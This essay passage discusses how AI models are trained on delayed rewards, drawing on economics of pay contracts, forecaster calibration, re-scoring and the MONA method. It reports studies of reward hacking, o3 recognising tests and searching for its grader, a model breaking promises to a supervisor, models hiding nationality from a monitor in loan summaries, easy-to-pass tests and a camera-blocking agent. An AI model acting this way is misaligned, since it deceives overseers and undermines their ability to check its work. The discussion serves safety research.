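Scoring rules can also train a model to say how sure it is of its own answers. The usual reward for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence *q* as well, and subtract a Brier penalty:

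reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model honestly reports *p* as its confidence, it earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, or 0.36 if *p* is 60%. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it avoids the penalty but earns 0.

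The logarithmic score lacks this protection because its penalties have no limit. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier one, the honest 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. A rule that works well for forecasting events can therefore favor wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer it gives a confidence for.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions, sometimes after removing the paragraphs that contained the answer. Calibration error was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but a model whose stated confidence is off by 21 points on average is still unreliable. The questions also had fixed answers that a program could check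 immediately, so the researchers didn't have to wait for events to happen or account for luck in how they turned out.

### Learning from lucky arguments

Reinforcing a winning forecast also reinforces the reasoning written before it. In the example with four forecasts, if the unlikely event happened, the model would become more likely to repeat the argument for 80%, however weak it was. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, worry that this teaches models to produce explanations that fit the result instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. This differs somewhat from hindsight because the model can't see the result while it writes. Training instead favors explanations whose forecasts happened to score well afterward.

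In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model according to which team won did not work, partly because the training updates corrupted its written reasoning. They instead based the reward on how often teams had won from similar positions in the past, and stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. A small model that forecast without written reasoning then became as well calibrated as the betting market.

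This remedy needs thousands of similar cases, which exist for football but not for ceasefire talks. Market prices can also substitute for the result and are available continuously, but Xu and colleagues point out that they include traders' errors and herding. A developer could also score the reasoning against a list of criteria, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) considers, because a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good support. This gives quick feedback, but the feedback is again based on approval.

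There is some evidence that the written reasoning of language models trained to forecast is a poor guide to how they reach their forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the material given to an 8-billion-parameter forecaster trained with reinforcement learning. In 23% of the cases where the missing article mattered most, the forecast changed but the stated reasoning didn't. They could also recover most of a larger model's answers before it had written any reasoning. When they planted false evidence, the stated reasoning omitted its influence less often, only 2.9% of the time. These results don't show that rewards for single outcomes caused the mismatch, but they do mean that a model's high score is weak evidence that its stated reasoning is good.

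### Why advice is harder to train

Once the outcome of an event is known, a developer can score any forecast of it. The answer to the tariff question determines the reward for all four sampled forecasts, and for any others the model might have made. In the electronics shop, by contrast, four different answers to a customer could lead to four different purchases, and a year later the shop would learn how only one of them turned out. To compare the four answers, a developer has to estimate what would have happened after the other three, the same problem that made the multiple sclerosis results so hard to interpret.

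A trained forecaster could help with those estimates. A developer might ask it how likely a customer who buys television B is to be satisfied with it a year later, and reward the adviser based on the answer. This would be a version of hindsight simulation with a simulator trained on real results. But the records of satisfaction with B would cover only people who chose it, and those people may differ from the ones the adviser steers towards it. The adviser could also gain reward from the forecaster's consistent mistakes, as it could from a simulator's.

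A forecast can be scored once it is known whether the event happened, but advice also needs a measure of success. Sometimes that measure can be money. The best system in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier project on training forecasters, made a profit of $52 in simulated bets on Polymarket, a 10% return. Real bets would have moved the prices, and Xu and colleagues note that in a major forecasting competition, predicting well was different from making profitable decisions. When the advice is about a treatment or a letter to an estranged brother, success depends on what the person wanted, and someone has to judge that.

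When a model is trained on events that have already finished, its forecasts can't change the results, so it can't gain reward by making the world easier to predict. Training on actions lacks this protection. Developers also lose it if they train on questions that are still open and people act on the forecasts. For example, a published forecast of a bank run could help cause one. Some developers have begun to use open questions. In FutureWorld, a system described by Xu and colleagues, a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet and receives its reward when they resolve.

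## Where the comparison with human pay fails for trained models

Neither a trader's bonus contract nor a model's reward function can cover everything the trader or model might do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts and reward functions on these grounds. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every situation, would need too much time and effort to describe them all, or can't prove afterwards what happened. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

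Some of the economists' advice carries over. Holmström and Milgrom's work on teachers suggests weakening the bonus for a measurable task if it draws effort away from one that nobody can measure. Similarly, a developer might reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that the weaker and less reliable rewards for accommodating other drivers still have some effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest basing the reward on the wider results of the work, an equivalent of selling a firm to its manager. A developer could reward a social network's photo-tagging system partly on the network's size, advertising revenue and any bad publicity. This supports outcome-grounded reward, because an offensive tag would then lower the reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

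*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same view to language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends it to groups of AI agents that may deceive people or each other. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* uses the economics of agency to argue against fears of an AI catastrophe. Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* concludes that findings from the principal-agent literature don't transfer easily to AI risk, partly because economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals.

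Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an employee has their own interests, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. They answer that if the reward differs from what people want, the system and its designer are still in conflict. That explains why a model's behaviour can diverge from its developer's wishes, but it doesn't show that a model responds to reward the way an employee responds to pay.

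### Acting on a reward before it arrives

A banker who reads about a new clawback rule can become more careful before losing any money. In training, a reward takes effect after the model has acted, when the training program uses it to update the model's weights. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, therefore suggests thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater". If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The updates needn't make the robot want reward, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

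American companies hired accountants in response to the SEC's clawback rule, although few have had to recover any pay. A model that doesn't anticipate reward won't respond to the threat of a penalty in this way. It learns only from the responses that developers score, so a penalty they almost never apply will teach it almost nothing.

The best reply is that a language model has already read a lot about AI before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that pretraining might change the argument. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) thought that a model might already understand reward well from reading research papers. Training could then strengthen any reasoning about reward that happened to earn a high score. Turner has since accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward itself a model's main goal.

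A model could act in anticipation of reward if it recognised that it was being graded, could guess what the grader favoured, and had done well in the past by acting on such guesses. There is now evidence of all three. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined a capabilities-focused part of o3's training. Over that period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed was grading it.

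In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader changed what it did. They made two copies of an o3 checkpoint, a version of the model's weights saved during training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

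A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This training changed the weights, but the researchers never rewarded either copy of the model for keeping or breaking promises. The late checkpoint had apparently learned to act on its beliefs about the grader, much as an employee might change their behavior after reading new bonus rules.

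These checkpoints had received no safety training, and the tests covered only a few kinds of task. The researchers can't rule out that some other feature of the documents affected the results, and they don't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for another purpose. However, the effect isn't limited to one company's models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 developed more unspoken reasoning about graders during training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

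If a model does anticipate reward, a developer could influence it by announcing that someone will check the results later. But the model might then behave well only if it believes the check will happen.

### What replaces the manager's impatience

A bank has to pay a manager more to accept a bonus that arrives late. A model in training has no other job to go to and no bills to pay, so the participation constraint, the need to offer terms the worker will accept, doesn't apply. Stanczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, but by rejection they mean that training fails to produce the desired output. A developer can't fix that by offering better terms. Some researchers propose that developers promise AI systems later payment in return for cooperation, which could work only for a system with goals that the payment would serve.

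Limited liability also stops mattering for trained models. In the earlier example of the careful worker, paying $20 for success and charging $20 for failure was cheaper than paying $40 for success and nothing for failure. Suppose a developer uses those numbers as rewards for four responses, two of which succeed, and the training program subtracts the average. Under either scheme, the successes end up with +20 and the failures with −20, so the updates are identical and the developer gains nothing by charging for failure. Luck still affects the outcomes, but the developer deals with it by collecting more examples instead of paying a risk premium.

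Waiting for results also slows learning. Suppose a developer needs 200 rounds of updates and wants each round to use results from the model produced by the previous one. If results take a week, the training takes almost four years. Scoring thousands of responses in parallel doesn't shorten the sequence. Meanwhile, users encounter mistakes that the developer hasn't yet found.

The developer can save time by continuing to update the model while the results come in, but the labels will then apply to an older model's outputs. Suppose last year's chatbot wrongly told 20% of customers that a television had 8K resolution, and today's tells only 0.1% of them. Last year's complaints correctly label the claim as false, but they are almost useless now because the model rarely makes that claim, and they provide no information about any new mistakes. The developer can weight each old example by how likely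 the current model is to repeat it, but most examples then count for very little and a few may count for a great deal, which makes the updates erratic.

In the model of deferred bonuses, the cost of obtaining a given level of effort was proportional to e^(*rT*)/*T*, where *r* was the manager's impatience and *T* the wait. A similar calculation works for training. If failures are rare and come to light at a steady rate, waiting twice as long doubles the expected difference in failures between a careful model and a careless one, while random variation grows only by a factor of the square root of two. The developer therefore needs half as many examples to tell them apart.

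Now suppose that examples go stale at a rate *s*, so that only a share e^(−*sT*) is still relevant after *T* months. The number the developer must collect is then proportional to e^(*sT*)/*T*, which is smallest when *T* is 1/*s*. The best wait therefore depends on how fast examples go stale, instead of on the manager's impatience. If half of the remaining examples become irrelevant every month, *s* is about 0.69 and the best wait is about six weeks. The table compares other waits with this one.

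| Wait for the result | Examples needed, compared with the best wait |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times as many |
| 3 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 181 times |

The half-life is invented, and real labels won't decay so neatly. A developer who also discounts later progress at a monthly rate *d* should wait only 1/(*s* + *d*) months. Unlike a bank, which has to take its managers' impatience as given, a developer can partly control the decay rate *s*. Labels last longer if they record lasting facts about the world, such as which televisions customers return, or if the developer updates the model less often. Hindsight simulation avoids the wait but risks training the model on a simulator's mistakes.

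### Re-scoring instead of clawback

A developer can also reward a response at once and correct the reward later. Cotra proposed this in the comments on her 2022 post about an imagined model called Alex. Peter McCluskey had written that a company in a hurry would favour training it could finish quickly, so Alex would probably learn to care mostly about near-term results. Cotra replied that the company could give Alex its best guess at the right reward immediately, then "keep editing it later as more information comes in". She thought most developers would do this by default, because it lets them benefit from later information without slowing training.

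The shop could score its chatbot on the customer's rating that day, revise the score if the customer returned the television, and revise it again after a year. This would be a form of clawback with no money to recover. A training program could re-score every response whose result it could trace.

However, correcting the score doesn't restore the model to what it would have been. In another comment, Cotra describes going back to the original action, editing its reward and running the update again. A toy model with a single weight, *θ*, shows what can go wrong. Let the chance that the chatbot makes a false claim be *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). Each time the developer scores the claim, a standard update adds

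4 × reward × (1 − *p*)

to *θ*, where 4 is the learning rate. The weight starts at zero, and the developer mistakenly gives the false claim a reward of +1 when it should have been −1.

| What the developer does | Chance of the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Gives the mistaken reward of +1 | 88% |
| Then gives −1 to cancel it | 82% |
| Gives −2 instead, to cancel it and add the correct penalty | 74% |
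| Gives the correct reward of −1 from the start | 12% |

The correction falls short because the size of an update depends on the current weights. When the chatbot already makes the claim 88% of the time, the same reward changes *θ* much less than it did at 50%. Real updates are far smaller than in this example, and repeated penalties would eventually make the claim rare. But in a large network, the direction of an update also depends on the current weights, and any training between the mistake and the correction has built on the mistake.

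Later training had uneven effects in OpenAI's study of o3, although the study didn't test re-scoring. After alignment training and other later stages, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses in one test, fell from 62.1% to 58.3% in another, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a third. Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because the model may still have relied on such reasoning without writing it down.

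The surest correction is to restore a copy of the weights saved before the mistake and repeat all the later training with the right scores. That takes a lot of computing power, and it can't be exact if the training relied on real customers' reactions. The restored model would say different things, and nobody can know how the customers would have reacted.

### Long horizons and short-sighted training

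Re-scoring may also teach a model to look further ahead. Cotra thought this would make AI systems more capable, since companies want systems that can plan, but also saw a danger, because a model might learn to accept a poor score now if it expected a favourable correction later. Another comment, which others in the thread credit to Carl Shulman, warned that re-scoring would give even AI systems doing short tasks a reason to care about who controlled their scores in the future. A third commenter objected that this follows only if the model values the reward itself, and that a model that had learned to value not hurting people would not care about later changes to its score. Cotra replied that training would still favour models that cared about long-run reward or something that follows from it.

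Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training that gives a model no reason to plan beyond what its overseers understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step *i* it maximises the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to take actions that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

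In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented data in which an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training rewarded the model's summary based on the decision that followed, so a hidden clue about nationality could raise accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The model learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, without mentioning either nationality. With MONA, the reward for the summary did not depend on the later decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

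Another model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

The gaming came back when the researchers let approval depend on an outcome. In this version of the loan experiment, they gave each summary to a second model with fixed weights and scored the summary by that model's decision. The first model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, which influenced the second model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues cite the result as a warning about the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose. For future superhuman systems, they would prefer approval based on foresight, with other methods to catch bad individual responses.

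MONA can't correct those responses by itself. Falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution takes one step, and MONA rewards it if the overseer believes it. Outcome-grounded reward is meant to solve this problem. Even without being deceived, an overseer can misjudge what will work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. The NHS, for example, wanted fewer smokers but paid GPs for recording who smoked and offering help. An overseer who approves of procedures that seem right could similarly train a model to follow them whether or not they work.

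Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may make a system less capable. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved in advance the brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. They therefore don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because developers could still usually detect and correct gaming in those systems. They also describe a compromise that counts rewards for the next few steps and uses the overseer's judgement for everything after that. In a small simulated world, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the model more likely to cheat by blocking a camera. When the overseer's foresight was less accurate, the model needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

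The number of linked actions matters more here than the number of months. Even if a developer waited a year to score one answer about a television, training would have no later actions to connect it with. An agent that ran the shop for a year and was rewarded on the final profit would take thousands of actions, and training would credit the early ones for making the later ones possible. MONA's protection would be most useful in this second case.

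Even a single answer can affect its own score by influencing the customer, just as the summaries affected theirs by influencing the second model. A shop's chatbot, for example, might persuade people to want whatever is in stock. A forecaster trained on events that have already finished can't influence them, so late outcomes are safest for training forecasters. The MONA experiments either had only two steps or took place in the simulated world, so they don't show whether rewards for year-long projects would give a language model distant goals of its own.

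### Careers, courts and professional norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a person paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that a court might make them pay for breaking it, that the employer might fire them and that other people would disapprove. They might also feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

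Some human pay schemes depend on this background. When family doctors in Tower Hamlets left the national points scheme, they kept up most of the work it had paid for. Holmström and Milgrom also assume, in their argument for a fixed wage, that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A developer who leaves a hard-to-measure quality out of the reward must rely on whatever habits earlier training left in the model.

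Language models learn about human norms from their training text, and many could probably explain why nobody should knock over the vase, but this doesn't guarantee that they will follow those norms. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise even in cases where its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict.

Legal scholars have considered whether courts could apply the missing pressure. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, alongside or instead of the people behind them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance to cover any damage they cause. Like malus, this would set the money aside before the harm occurs.

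A penalised AI agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas a person can't easily take on a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the same problem for reputation, which is a weak restraint if whoever controls an agent can easily abandon its identity and start again. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that pay and penalties rely on, and that the problem is often a lack of competence. On that view, financial incentives make more sense for the companies that build and use AI agents, since they can lose money and customers and appear in court.

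### Training the same model twice

Researchers can't rerun a banker's career from 2016 with three-year deferral, so they have to compare different bankers. Analysts evaluating the multiple sclerosis scheme likewise had to compare treated British patients with old records of untreated Canadians.

A developer can copy a model and change one thing, as Højmark and colleagues did. To choose a horizon, the developer could train separate copies on results after a week, a month and six months, then compare what happens to each copy's customers after a year. Training involves some randomness, so the developer would need several copies for each horizon. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method in the programming experiment and five with each in the loan experiment. They also gave the trained models the same loan applications with only the nationality changed, which showed directly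 that nationality affected the decisions.

These comparisons become less reliable if models recognise them as tests. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model treated a grader's stated preference as a trap and chose the answer it predicted the test's designers wanted. A shop also can't return its customers to the start. It can randomly assign copies of a chatbot to different customers, but it still has to wait a year to learn which of them are happy with their televisions.
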